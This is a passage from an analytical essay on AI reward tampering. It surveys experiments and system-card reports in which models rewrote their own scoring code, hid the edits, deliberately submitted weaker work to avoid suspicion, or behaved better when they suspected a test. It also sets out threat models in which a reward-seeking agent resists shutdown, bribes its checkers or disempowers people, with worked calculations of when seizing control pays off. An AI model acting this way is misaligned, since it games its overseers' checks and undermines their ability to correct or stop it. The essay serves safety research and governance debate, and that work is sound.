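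On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The fine-tuning documents never mentioned editing tests, and a narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't explain why a model also adopted the grader's preferred way of building lists. The cheating seems to have come with a broader tendency to please the grader.

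Theorists generally expect an agent to tamper because it already wants reward, but here rewarding models for tampering appears to have made them care more about the grader. If so, leaving a test file unguarded during training could have this effect too, as well as spoiling a few training examples.

Kimi's smaller change has at least two possible explanations. Redwood had noticed that Kimi became reward-seeking more slowly and reasoned about it less openly. The documents were also about OpenAI's graders and leaders, who may have little relevance to a model from another company.

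The original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to use, also leaned towards the grader, by 33 points. This suggests that the lean isn't limited to unfinished checkpoints. But the result concerns harmless matters of style, and Kimi, another released model, leaned towards the grader by only 2 points.

According to Højmark and colleagues, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that rewarding models for behaviour their developers didn't intend can lead to misbehaviour in situations unlike the ones in training. A partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer's prompt asks for the bad behaviour during training. Cheating then counts as following instructions, so what the developer asked for conflicts less with what training rewards. Models trained this way can still generalise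 badly.

### The model that rewrote its own reward

The experiments described above either reinforced tampering directly or left the reward channel out of reach. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an earlier experiment that put the reward channel within reach without directly reinforcing tampering. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, with worse cheating possible at each stage. At first it could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. Later it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work appeared finished.

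In the final setting, the model could read and edit a version of its own code, including the code that calculated its reward. The researchers never trained it there, so any tampering had to come from what it had learned in the earlier stages.

The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%. In seven of those 45, it also altered a file to hide this. In one example, it changed the code to return a perfect score of 100 every time and didn't tell the user. In the notation used earlier, it had written its own function d. A model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have made about 137.

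A rate of 0.14% is low for a single trial, but a system that runs constantly would have many chances to tamper. If trials were independent, it would have about a 75% chance of tampering at least once in 1,000 of them. A real training run could also make tampering more common by reinforcing any edit that raised the reward. Anthropic didn't test this, because the model never trained in the setting where it could tamper.

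The researchers then tried to reduce the tampering by training away the model's sycophancy, the earliest and mildest form of cheating. Tampering fell substantially but remained clearly more common than in the model trained only to be helpful. Adding standard training to be helpful, honest and harmless made no significant difference. A developer who notices and corrects sycophancy might therefore also remove most of a tendency to tamper without knowing that some remains.

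The setting was very artificial. The researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and given it a hidden scratchpad for planning. They made no claim about how often the models of the time would tamper in realistic conditions. They also didn't test why the model tampered. It may have been seeking a higher reward, or it may have learned to make a check pass whenever it can edit the check. In the second case, it might rewrite a reward function for much the same reason that it altered the checklist.

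### Language models in the safety gridworlds

In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles for testing reinforcement learners. In several of them, the agent receives only the observed reward, while a hidden score tracks the intended one. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned these puzzles into text and gave them to language models.

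In the puzzle closest to tampering, the agent can water dry tomato plants or use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. Using the bucket raises the observed reward without helping the plants.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Three of the four models received more reward than their gardening deserved. Çağatan and Zhao see this as consistent with exploiting what the agent observes. It is weak evidence that the models sought reward, because the prompts gave only the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves, without describing the goal or what would earn reward. A model could have ended up at the bucket for reasons unrelated to reward. All four models also fell far short of the roughly 55 points available, which an agent determined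 to tamper would have approached.

Another puzzle has a shortcut that carries a penalty only if a supervisor is present. An agent that understood the rules and wanted reward would take the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. The language models took it whether or not the supervisor was there. Their observed reward was higher than their hidden score, as it would be for an agent gaming the supervisor, but they seem to have ignored the supervisor altogether.

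Safe behaviour can be equally accidental. In a puzzle about shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score because it didn't resist being switched off. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square that shuts the agent down for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao tested whether missing instructions explained the poor results. In their puzzle, an agent should complete laps of a track but can earn reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score rose from −9 to 22 when it was told to complete laps, while the Thinking version scored 48 without being told. The instruction closed a little over half of the gap between the two models, so much of the apparent gaming may have been confusion about the task, although Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the prompt wasn't the main problem.

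They also trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. In the lap puzzle, the two largest learned to game the task by stepping back and forth. This earned them about 22 points of observed reward, less than half the 50 or so they would have earned by completing proper laps. Their hidden score was near zero, while proper laps would have earned about 50 there too.

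Çağatan and Zhao's explanation is that the models are competent enough to find a nearby source of reward at once, and that training then reinforces this behaviour before they discover anything better. Finer-grained feedback, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer memory of past moves didn't solve the problem. Like Metoyer's agents, which failed to learn a task once they could press a reset button, these models are hard to describe as maximising reward, because they repeated whatever had worked first. The training experiments left out the tomato puzzle, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning would have made tampering more common.

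### What developers report about recent models

Developers now look for signs of reward-seeking in their own models and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new releases. Højmark and colleagues collect several findings from Anthropic's cards. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A monitor of the model's internal activity also found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

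The card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model internally distinguished environments that were easy to hack from those that were harder, and that the distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This effect isn't necessarily sinister, because the representation might only have helped the model answer in the required way, as thinking about the examiner can help a student.

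OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that reasoning about how the model's work would be graded, rewarded or monitored increased slightly during training. The increase varied between sets of training data. OpenAI calls this reasoning "metagaming" and distinguishes it from cases where the model appears to act on such reasoning in a way that undermines a test.

Astra's actual conduct was better than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, Astra received fewer flags for reward hacking. OpenAI also set very hard security challenges and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding test system, which the models had no permission to attack. Sol attacked the system in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after the attack on Hugging Face in July. Training had already penalised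 cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

Part of the improvement may come from Astra noticing that it is being tested. In the replayed coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Serious misbehaviour of all kinds still fell by a similar amount when OpenAI excluded cases in which either model mentioned being evaluated. But according to the same card, Astra is less likely than earlier models to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so this check could miss more of its awareness than before.

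The same difficulty arises with Anthropic's newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, an AI judge using readings of the model's internal activity concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the card's wording makes even these figures hard to interpret, and the card gives little information about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

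In peralice's experiment, telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark greatly reduced its cheating, but it still seemed to exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. This fits a model that behaves well where it expects someone to check, which would count as reward-seeking under Højmark's broad definition. However, peralice told the model only that the benchmark measured behaviour, not what it rewarded, so the model might also have taken this as a hint about what the user wanted.

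A few reports also describe tampering. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, mentions two cases from tests of dangerous capabilities in which the model altered the scoring system to give itself perfect scores every time. Højmark and colleagues describe another case, in which the model accessed the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect one might look suspicious.

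These cases are more worrying than the gridworld results, because the model could interpret the scoring well enough to change it or to take into account who might check. They are also closer to ordinary use than Anthropic's 2024 experiment, which led its model towards tampering step by step. But the scores come from tests that measure a model and don't normally train it, so changing them makes the model look better without giving it any reward in the learning-algorithm sense.

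### How strong is the evidence?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of properties that might let an AI escape human control. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

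Uuk and colleagues rated reward hacking, in the broad sense that includes tampering, as "weakly plausible". The grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence and isn't an estimate of probability. It rests on Anthropic's 2024 experiment, which they rated "proceed with caution" on all three questions, and a 2025 study of reasoning models that gamed their tasks. They accept that models can behave this way but doubt whether the experiments show that models would do so without special training or prompting.

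That doubt was reasonable given the evidence graded, but the review's search for studies ended in August 2025, and it covers only models available up to the middle of that year. It leaves out the o3 experiment and every system card from 2026. The review also rated it "weakly implausible" that models have situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge of their own circumstances. The newer cards make that judgement look out of date. METR's measurements of gamed scores, some from ordinary evaluations, also weaken the objection that gaming needs special conditions.

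The objection still has force for reward-seeking and tampering. The o3 experiment used short tasks and implanted beliefs, and the clearest cases of tampering come from settings that researchers built. Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b comes closest to combining reward-seeking with tampering, since it edits its tests and sides strongly with its grader, but Redwood's training had rewarded those edits.

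None of these sources reports a model that took lasting control of its training reward while its developer tried to prevent this. They also don't report a model that worked honestly for reward while waiting for a better chance to seize the reward channel, though a record of honest work can't rule out that a model is waiting.

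## Why would an agent that controls its own reward endanger people?

An agent that has soldered its reward wire to a battery gets the maximum reward no matter what anyone else does. It might then have no reason to do anything more, in which case the designer would have a useless machine but nobody would be harmed.

### The harmless wirehead

The best-known version of this objection is a tongue-in-cheek tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach. He wrote that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function", and called this the "Lebowski theorem" after the idle hero of *The Big Lebowski*. The 2018 blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents it as an answer to Nick Bostrom's worry about an AI that wrecks the world to make paperclips.

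A forum essay called *The Lebowski Theorem* makes a fuller case, using the example of an AI that maximises the number of smiles it detects. Such an AI might turn the solar system into tiny molecular smiley faces, but it would be easier, faster and less risky to feed pictures of smiley faces into its own cameras, raise its smile counter directly, or bribe somebody to change its code. Tampering seems to have the same advantages over every catastrophic way of getting reward. If so, the option to tamper protects people, and designers who train an AI never to tamper remove that protection.

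According to the essay, most safety researchers reply that an advanced AI would know that tampering with its counter isn't success, just as a chess program would understand that editing its tally of wins isn't winning. The essay answers that an AI that understands winning this well should also understand what its designers mean by avoiding harm, which would make safe AI easy to build. That doesn't follow, because an AI can understand what people mean without caring about it. But the researchers' reply doesn't help with a pure reward-maximiser either, since it wants the reward itself and has no objection to tampering with the counter.

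The Lebowski theorem is probably right that a reward-maximiser would first hack its reward, but the agent would still have a reason to act afterwards. A commenter on the essay points out that people would turn off an AI within a few days if it only hacked its reward, whereas an AI that built a second AI to protect its reward could keep it at the maximum until the sun burns out.

In the earlier worked example, with γ = 0.99, five periods of maximum reward are worth 4.9, while honest waiting is worth 40.2. The agent therefore gains from seizing its reward only if it can also keep what it has seized.

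Another commenter finds the words "bother" and "harder" strange because they seem to assume a lazy AI. People avoid effort partly because it tires them, but a reward-maximiser has a reason to avoid effort only if it lowers the reward.

### Guarding the signal

In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a 2022 article in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that has put a paper marked 1 in front of the camera that reads its reward. Its goal is then to keep a 1 in view forever. An asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person could interfere, and the agent can always use more energy to make this less likely. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

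In the University of Oxford's account of the argument, the agent would spend an extraordinary amount of energy guarding against the remote possibility of a comet hitting its sensors. That would leave people no energy for growing food, and they would die even if the agent was not trying to hurt them.

The conclusion also requires that an agent could gain this much power and that a sufficiently advanced one would beat humans in a direct contest. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen puts the chance of such a catastrophe above 35%.

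In a 2024 interview on the Center for AI Policy Podcast, Cohen argued that advanced reinforcement learners will probably be extremely good at maximising reward, and that truly maximising expected reward requires eliminating potential threats. He complained that many academics dismiss this argument as speculation without finding fault with either claim. But the second claim holds only if the agent gains more reward from eliminating a threat than it gives up.

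The earlier model, again with invented numbers, can show when it does. A seized channel is worth S = 1/(1 − γ(1 − s)), where s is the chance of losing it after each period. Perfect protection would raise this to 1/(1 − γ). The table shows what the agent gains by reducing the risk from 0.1% per period.

| γ | Value at 0.1% risk | Gain from halving the risk | Gain from removing it | Halvings worth buying if each costs 1 |
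|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9.91 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 91.0 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 3 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 167 | 500 | 9 |

Each further halving adds less reward than the one before. With γ = 0.99, the first four add 4.3, 2.3, 1.2 and 0.6 times one period's reward, and the tenth adds 0.01. If the agent has to give up one period's reward for each halving, it stops after three, and a short-sighted agent makes none.

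However, the gain never reaches zero, so an agent that gives up nothing for protection never has a reason to stop adding more. Cohen and Hutter's agent gives up nothing because it has no other use for energy. If every halving took twice as much energy as the last, ten halvings together would take about a thousand times as much as the first, and the agent would still want an eleventh. A real computer would eventually round the gain to zero, but with γ = 0.99 and values stored to seven significant figures, that would take about 20 halvings, which together would use about a million times the energy of the first.

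More energy may not always bring more safety. It may not reduce some threats, and a huge fortress could have accidents of its own. The danger also depends on how much energy each step takes. If a small bunker provides nearly all the possible protection, even a modest disincentive might stop the agent before it did much damage. But if useful protection requires a large share of the world's energy, an agent that stops after three halvings could still be disastrous.

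Taking resources from people also carries a risk, because they may fight back. Suppose an attempt to reduce the risk from s to s′ has a chance q of failing, and failure ends the reward for good. The attempt is worthwhile if (1 − q)S′ is greater than S, where S′ is the value of the safer channel. This simplifies to

q < γ(s − s′)S

An agent with γ = 0.5 should accept at most a 0.05% chance of failure to halve a 0.1% risk. The limit is 4.5% with γ = 0.99 and 25% with γ = 0.999. A fairly patient agent would therefore leave people alone if they posed only a small threat and had a one-in-ten chance of defeating it. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion holds only if the agent is almost sure to win, very patient, or already in serious danger from people.

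### An agent that lives to survive

Ring and Orseau reached a related result in 2011 without any assumption about energy. They had already shown that an agent that nothing could damage would find it attractive to seize its reward through a delusion box, which lets an agent set its own reward. They then put the agent's code inside its environment, where other things could read and rewrite it, and compared the reward-maximiser with a *survival agent*, which scores 1 whenever its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

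Ring and Orseau argue that the two are equivalent in a special case with these conditions:

- The agent's code can be only one of two programs, the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box report a reward of 0.
- The agent can falsify its reward without losing any other information about the world, including what its true reward would have been.
- The agent already knows how its environment works, so it has nothing to learn, and it acts optimally.

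The agent sets its reward to 1 as long as its original program is running. If anything replaces that program with the simpleton, the reward becomes 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the agent's code has survived, so the two agents give every possible future the same score. They also look equally far ahead, so they choose the same actions. Ring and Orseau think an agent that has to learn about its environment would end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove it.

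The equivalence depends heavily on there being only two programs. Suppose a third program only kept the box set to 1. A survival agent would resist being replaced by it, but a reward-maximiser that counted the later rewards as its own would have no reason to object. The reward-maximiser needs to preserve whatever keeps its reward at 1, which may or may not include itself. This difference does little to protect people, because they could interfere with what either agent needs to preserve.

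Ring and Orseau also argue that a survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. If it believes that an action temporarily deletes its code, it may never try that action again, even if the danger has passed. This caution might deter it from an untested attack on people.

### The bear and its trainer

People are likely to be the main threat to an agent's control of its reward channel because they have a reason to take it back, whereas a hazard such as an asteroid would hit it only by chance. For example, if an agent rewarded for tidying an office seizes the channel, a designer who notices that the office is still untidy will inspect the channel.

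Bengio and colleagues compare the agent to a bear. A trainer can teach a cub to behave by rewarding it with fish. Once the cub has grown into a grizzly that understands its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hand and has little reason to care what the trainer wants. They also compare some modern safety methods to building a cage around the cub without knowing whether it will hold the adult.

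The analogy of a bear trained with fish explains why good behaviour in training may not last, but it understates the danger once an agent has seized its reward. A bear can stop when it has eaten enough, but an agent that wants the maximum reward at every future step has to keep people from taking back control of the reward. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would therefore hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking over, and might then disempower or eliminate people so that they couldn't turn it off.

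Suppose people account for nine-tenths of the 0.1% risk in the worked example. Ending their interference raises the value of the channel from 91.0 to 99.0, and perfect protection against everything else would add only another 1.0. The agent should accept up to an 8% chance of failure to end that interference. If people are trying to retake the channel, with a 2% chance of success each period, the channel is worth only 33.4 and the agent should accept up to a 66% chance of failure. Determined resistance makes the agent more willing to risk an attempt to stop people from interfering, unless it also makes that attempt much less likely to succeed.

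The agent could protect its reward without attacking people. Ring and Orseau list hiding and negotiating, as well as eliminating threats, as options for an agent seeking a safe place to use its delusion box. The agent may also need people for a long time. Bengio and colleagues note that it would want electricity and replacement parts, which could lead it to control much of human society and its infrastructure. While people still run the power stations, killing them would probably end the reward too, so the agent has a reason to control people first and to build machines that can replace them.

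Using other AI systems as guards may not help. One plan for supervising powerful AI is to have slightly weaker systems check its work. In the 2024 interview, Cohen objected that if the checkers also maximise reward, a strong agent could always offer them more than people can, because if it took over it could set all their rewards to the maximum.

### When the danger is small

A short horizon removes most of an agent's motive to protect a reward channel it has seized. With γ = 0.5, even perfect protection adds only 0.002 to the channel's value, so almost any drawback or risk outweighs the gain.

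Counting reward only within a task can have the same effect if the task ends before the agent can influence the wider world. Cohen describes a design in which an agent works with a person in a sealed room. When the person presses the button to leave, the task ends before the door opens. The agent may understand how its advice will affect the outside world, but those effects come too late to change any reward it cares about. Cohen concedes that this would make the agent inconvenient for some uses because it couldn't interact quickly with the economy.

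An agent with limited goals could also be safe, but capping its reward isn't enough. Cohen and Hutter's agent can never get more than 1 per period, yet it still has a reason to make that 1 more certain. To be safe this way, an agent would have to settle for a good enough chance of getting it. With γ = 0.99, the maximum discounted total is 100. An agent satisfied with 90 would have no reason to improve a channel worth 91.0, but it would have a reason to act if people reduced the channel's value to 33.4.

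### How less ambitious systems could still cost people control

Alex Mallen's 2026 essay for Redwood Research considers fitness-seekers, systems that want reward or something close to it, such as being deployed. Mallen thinks they are safer than schemers in several ways. It often takes little to satisfy them. Separate copies don't automatically share a goal, so one copy might report another's misconduct to earn reward for itself. Many have no reason to wait for a better opportunity to misbehave, so developers are likely to notice their misbehaviour early. But Mallen also describes four ways they could contribute to a loss of human control, and calls the analysis speculative.

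The earliest danger is what Mallen calls "Potemkin work", which looks good wherever somebody might check it but is poor underneath. Developers increasingly use AI to develop AI. They can test fairly easily whether a new model is more capable, but they have a much harder time telling whether safety research is any good. Sloppy AI work could therefore speed up capabilities more than safety and leave developers with false confidence in their plans. This can happen without the agent seizing its reward, and it is the best supported of the four dangers, given how often recent models have gamed their tests. Mallen adds that sloppiness could help if it slowed AI development enough for people to do the safety work themselves.

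The system's motives might also change after training. One copy could acquire an ambitious goal by chance, from a very large task, or while trying to cover up an earlier lie. It might start to question its aims after realising that nobody is giving out reward any more. It could then spread the new goal to other copies through shared memory or code. Mallen expects long-term goals to have an advantage, because a system that cares only about its current reward has less reason to protect its motives or pass them on. Mallen's example of a trait spreading is a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X.

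If a system takes few resources to satisfy, an ambitious AI or a person trying to seize power could easily bribe it by promising reward in return for help. The promise would be credible if the takeover looked likely to succeed, since the winner would need almost no resources to keep it. Mallen thinks a system might even help a likely winner that had never contacted it, in the hope of a reward later.

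The fourth danger is closest to Cohen and Hutter's argument. A sufficiently capable system might take over because force had become the most reliable way to get what it wanted, even if people would have given it freely. Mallen shares some of the scepticism that a system seeking reward on its current task would want to take over the world. But such a system might not trust unpredictable people to keep rewarding it, especially if it cared about reward over a longer period. Mallen adds that competition and reflection might by then have given such systems more ambitious goals.

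### The proposal to ban dangerous long-term planners

Cohen has argued since at least 2024 that governments should stop developers from building the most dangerous agents. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposed restrictions on "long-term planning agents". These are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer the plans they expect to best serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Patient reinforcement learners are the main example.

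The proposal would forbid developers to build such agents above a certain level of capability, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory. Its premise, quoted in the press release *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), is that an advanced system told to maximise its reward has a strong incentive "to take humans out of the loop" if they ever withhold that reward. Cohen and colleagues did not think any system at the time was capable enough to threaten human existence.

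They wanted a ban because they expected safety tests to fail for the most capable agents. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, explains that to find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers have to give it an opportunity, which it might take. In the podcast interview, Cohen considered faking the opportunity. This could work for years, until an agent recognised the test and behaved well to pass it. The recent models that cheat less when told they are in a benchmark make this concern more concrete.

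Regulators would also have to decide which systems to ban. Cohen suggested listing dangerous capabilities and estimating how much computation an agent would need to acquire them. Systems that only imitate people would be exempt. He accepted that the rules would ban some harmless agents, and that some long-term planners could be "magnificent" if anyone knew how to build them safely. The exemption is hard to apply to modern language models, which combine imitation with reinforcement learning. In 2024, Cohen called them an "unholy hybrid" and said they were technically reinforcement learners, though not very strong ones.

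The worry has some support among researchers. For example, *Position* (2025), which argues that regulators should judge AI agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, cites Cohen and colleagues on existential risk. US lawmakers have mostly considered other remedies. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligence outright. That ban is closer to the 2024 proposal. Kennedy's planned bill would instead require developers to include a shutdown mechanism, which a reward-maximiser would have a reason to disable. Neither bill had a date for a vote.

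*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three further bills before Congress in December. All would set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, but as described there, none singles out agents by how far ahead they plan. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to the controls that Cohen and colleagues wanted. It would let a government body require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources that go into developing them. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. It would also rely on government testing before models are deployed, which Cohen and colleagues expect to be either dangerous or uninformative for a sufficiently capable planner.

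## Can the designer make waiting the better choice?

A designer who can't remove an agent's desire for reward can still change what the agent gains by acting on that desire. In the earlier calculation, an agent seizes its reward channel when its chance of success exceeds a threshold. The designer can try to lower that chance by making seizure harder, or raise the threshold by making seizure less rewarding or waiting more rewarding.

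### Signed rewards

In their 2012 paper on confined AI, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered signing the reward signal cryptographically. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check. The designer might sign the message "reward 1 for task 57", and the agent's reward program would ignore any message without a valid signature. Without the task number, the agent could record one genuine message and replay it forever.

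If rewards must be signed, an agent gains nothing by sending its own pulse down the wire. It could still steal the key, threaten the person who holds it, or fool that person into signing. It could also rewrite the program that checks signatures to accept anything. That program is probably the weakest point, since it may run on the same computer as the agent.

### Bostrom's reward tokens

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that *Reward button alignment* quotes at length, Bostrom suggested giving an AI a goal that would make it easier to control. He starts with an AI whose only goal is that nobody ever presses a certain red button in a bunker. The button can be made of Play-Doh, because the AI cares about the press, not any effect it has. The AI will behave as long as it believes that serving its designer is more likely to keep the button unpressed than rebelling is.

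A refinement replaces the button with "cryptographic reward tokens", secret keys that the designer generates before creating the AI. The designer builds the AI to value receiving these keys, and overwriting a reward number in memory would not give it one. The designer stores the keys securely, hands them out at a steady rate while the AI cooperates, and destroys them if it tries to take them. To steal the keys, the AI would have to reach them before anyone could destroy them.

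Bostrom also caps the AI's total utility. If the maximum is 1, the first token gives the AI 99% of it and each later token gives 99% of what remains, so the first three tokens are worth 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.000099. This works like a discount factor of 0.01 per token, which gives the AI a very short horizon. Securing a million extra tokens after the first would add at most 0.01 to its utility.

Bostrom concludes that the AI will always cooperate if it believes that defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating carries less than 1%. To check this, suppose that losing a token ends the supply. Let q be the chance of receiving each token and V the value of the whole supply. After each token, the AI faces the same prospect at a hundredth of the size, so

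V = q(0.99 + 0.01V), which gives V = 0.99q / (1 − 0.01q)

With a 1% risk per token, q is 0.99 and cooperating is worth about 0.990. An AI that defects has at most a 98% chance of getting the next token. Even if it is then certain to get all the others, defecting is worth no more than 0.98. Cooperating is therefore worth about 0.01 more, and its advantage is proportionally the same at every later token.

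The conclusion depends on what the AI loses when a theft fails. If its utility depends only on how many tokens it has collected, and it loses one token in a failed theft while the supply continues, the next token will be worth 0.99 in place of the lost one. The AI has lost only time, which doesn't affect its utility. The designer must therefore destroy the whole stock after a failed theft, or attach each value to a particular token so that the AI can't make up the loss later.

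The steep fall in value has another drawback. After three tokens, only a millionth of the AI's possible utility is left to gain. If the AI wants anything else even slightly, that desire will soon matter more than further tokens.

### Does the agent trust the designer?

All these risks are the AI's own estimates, and it may not trust the designer to deliver. The AI should steal if it thinks its chance of success is above a threshold, which is almost exactly the probability it gives to the designer delivering each token to a cooperative AI. Suppose it thinks it has a 92% chance of stealing the whole stock. It should wait if it thinks the designer is 95% likely to deliver each token, but steal if it thinks the designer is only 90% likely to.

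Bostrom's own objections explain why that trust might be low. The operator might change his mind, raise the standard, fail to recognise good work or become incapacitated. If the AI gave each of these problems an independent 3% chance per token, it would expect to receive the token only 89% of the time. An AI that isn't confined might be almost sure that a theft would succeed, which Bostrom compares to taking candy from a baby.

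He also objects that the scheme assumes the designer can tell whether the AI's work is in the designer's interest. If the AI can earn a token with work that only looks good, secure storage won't make it do better work.

The AI may be unable to rule out that it lives in a computer simulation, which might help the designer. Bostrom thinks this uncertainty could radically change the AI's reasoning. For example, an easy chance to steal the keys might look like a test.

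Byrnes thinks the passage is dated, because developers don't know how to give a modern AI a chosen utility function. He believes they could keep the basic idea by training an agent to want tokens, much as they might train it to want button presses. They could also divide control among several people, so that releasing a token required a minimum number of them to agree. *Reward button alignment* still rates all this as only marginally better than a button on a wall.

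### Paying the agent unless it misbehaves

Tokens make reward harder to steal, but the AI still has to earn each one. Mallen's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Redwood Research, March 2026) proposes that developers give an AI nearly everything it wants that is easy to provide, unless they catch it undermining their control. Mallen calls this satiation and compares the desire for reward to hunger. A good person can be hungry, but almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

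The essay also gives the example of a hungry dog, which works well for a trainer who controls all the food. The dog is less reliable if the trainer can't see it or if somebody has spilled food nearby. Mallen thinks safety research done by AIs is more like these cases, because developers can't easily check it. Mallen would therefore rather feed the dog first.

Some desires cost little to satisfy. If an AI wants a high score from a grader, the developer can give it one. If it wants training to reinforce its behaviour, the developer can calculate the update using a reward of 1 without deploying the updated model. A footnote in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* estimates that doing this for every output would add about 70% to the cost of running the AI. An AI that wanted influence over the models doing a company's most important work would be much more expensive to satisfy.

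Unlike the agent in Byrnes's billion-dollar contract, a satiated agent gets nearly the full reward even if it fails its task, as long as nobody catches it undermining the developers. A hard task or a strict test therefore gives it much less reason to seize the reward channel.

Mallen illustrates the benefit with Alex, the AI in a takeover story by Ajeya Cotra. Alex wants reward and sometimes subverts its developers to get it. Training against the misbehaviour they catch mostly teaches Alex to avoid getting caught. In Mallen's version, the developers promise to satisfy Alex's easily satisfied desires, so Alex admits what it wants. They give it a reward of 1 after every task in which they don't catch it undermining them, plus a small bonus for good work. Alex now gains little from taking over. Mallen admits that such a convenient desire is unlikely to arise naturally.

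### How much is enough?

To find the right payment, the developer gives the AI real choices:

1. Pick a task like those the AI will do once deployed.
2. Fix a neutral outcome for an AI that gets caught, such as the average reward over the last 10,000 training steps.
3. Choose a satiation level U, such as 0.99.
4. Find a payment that the AI likes exactly as much as a gamble. The gamble has a probability U of giving it whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise leaves it with the neutral outcome.

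The developer repeats this for other tasks until they can predict the right payment. If the AI values the best cheap outcome at 1 and the neutral outcome at 0, the gamble is worth U, so the matching payment is also worth U.

Now suppose the AI believes with probability t that the developer will pay. Cooperating is worth Ut, or slightly more with a bonus. If a successful seizure would give the AI the best cheap outcome and a failed one would leave it with the neutral outcome, an attempt with probability p of success is worth p. The AI should therefore cooperate as long as

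p < Ut

With U = 0.99 and t = 0.9, the limit is 0.89. If t falls to 0.5, the limit is about 0.5, however large the promised reward.

Harsher punishment would add little. If failure were as bad for the AI as the best payment is good, the limit would rise only from 0.89 to 0.95. Mallen prefers a neutral outcome anyway, to avoid threatening the AI.

The AI might prefer the gamble of subverting control to any fixed reward for cooperating. In that case, the developer can offer it a gamble for cooperating too. An AI that cooperates gets the best outcome the developer can provide cheaply with probability U + (1 − U) × task score, where the score runs from 0 to 1. With U = 0.99, an AI that scores 0 has a 99% chance of that outcome, and one that scores 1 is certain to get it. An AI that the developer catches subverting control has no chance of getting it.

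The procedure assumes that the AI's desires concern one task at a time. If the AI wants the developer to keep its weights (the numbers that training has adjusted) permanently, the developer can't honestly test different offers, because it can only keep the weights or not. A patient AI that wants reward must also trust the developer to keep providing it. As in the earlier worked case, generous rewards alone won't deter such an AI much if the arrangement might end. Satiation should therefore work best for AIs with short horizons, unless the developer can make a very reliable long-term promise.

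### A small trial with Claude

Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6 by showing it a draft of the essay and asking how the Stamp Act had contributed to the American Revolution. Claude could also choose between two offers. One was a $50 donation to a charity of its choice, plus $5 for good work. The other was a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most.

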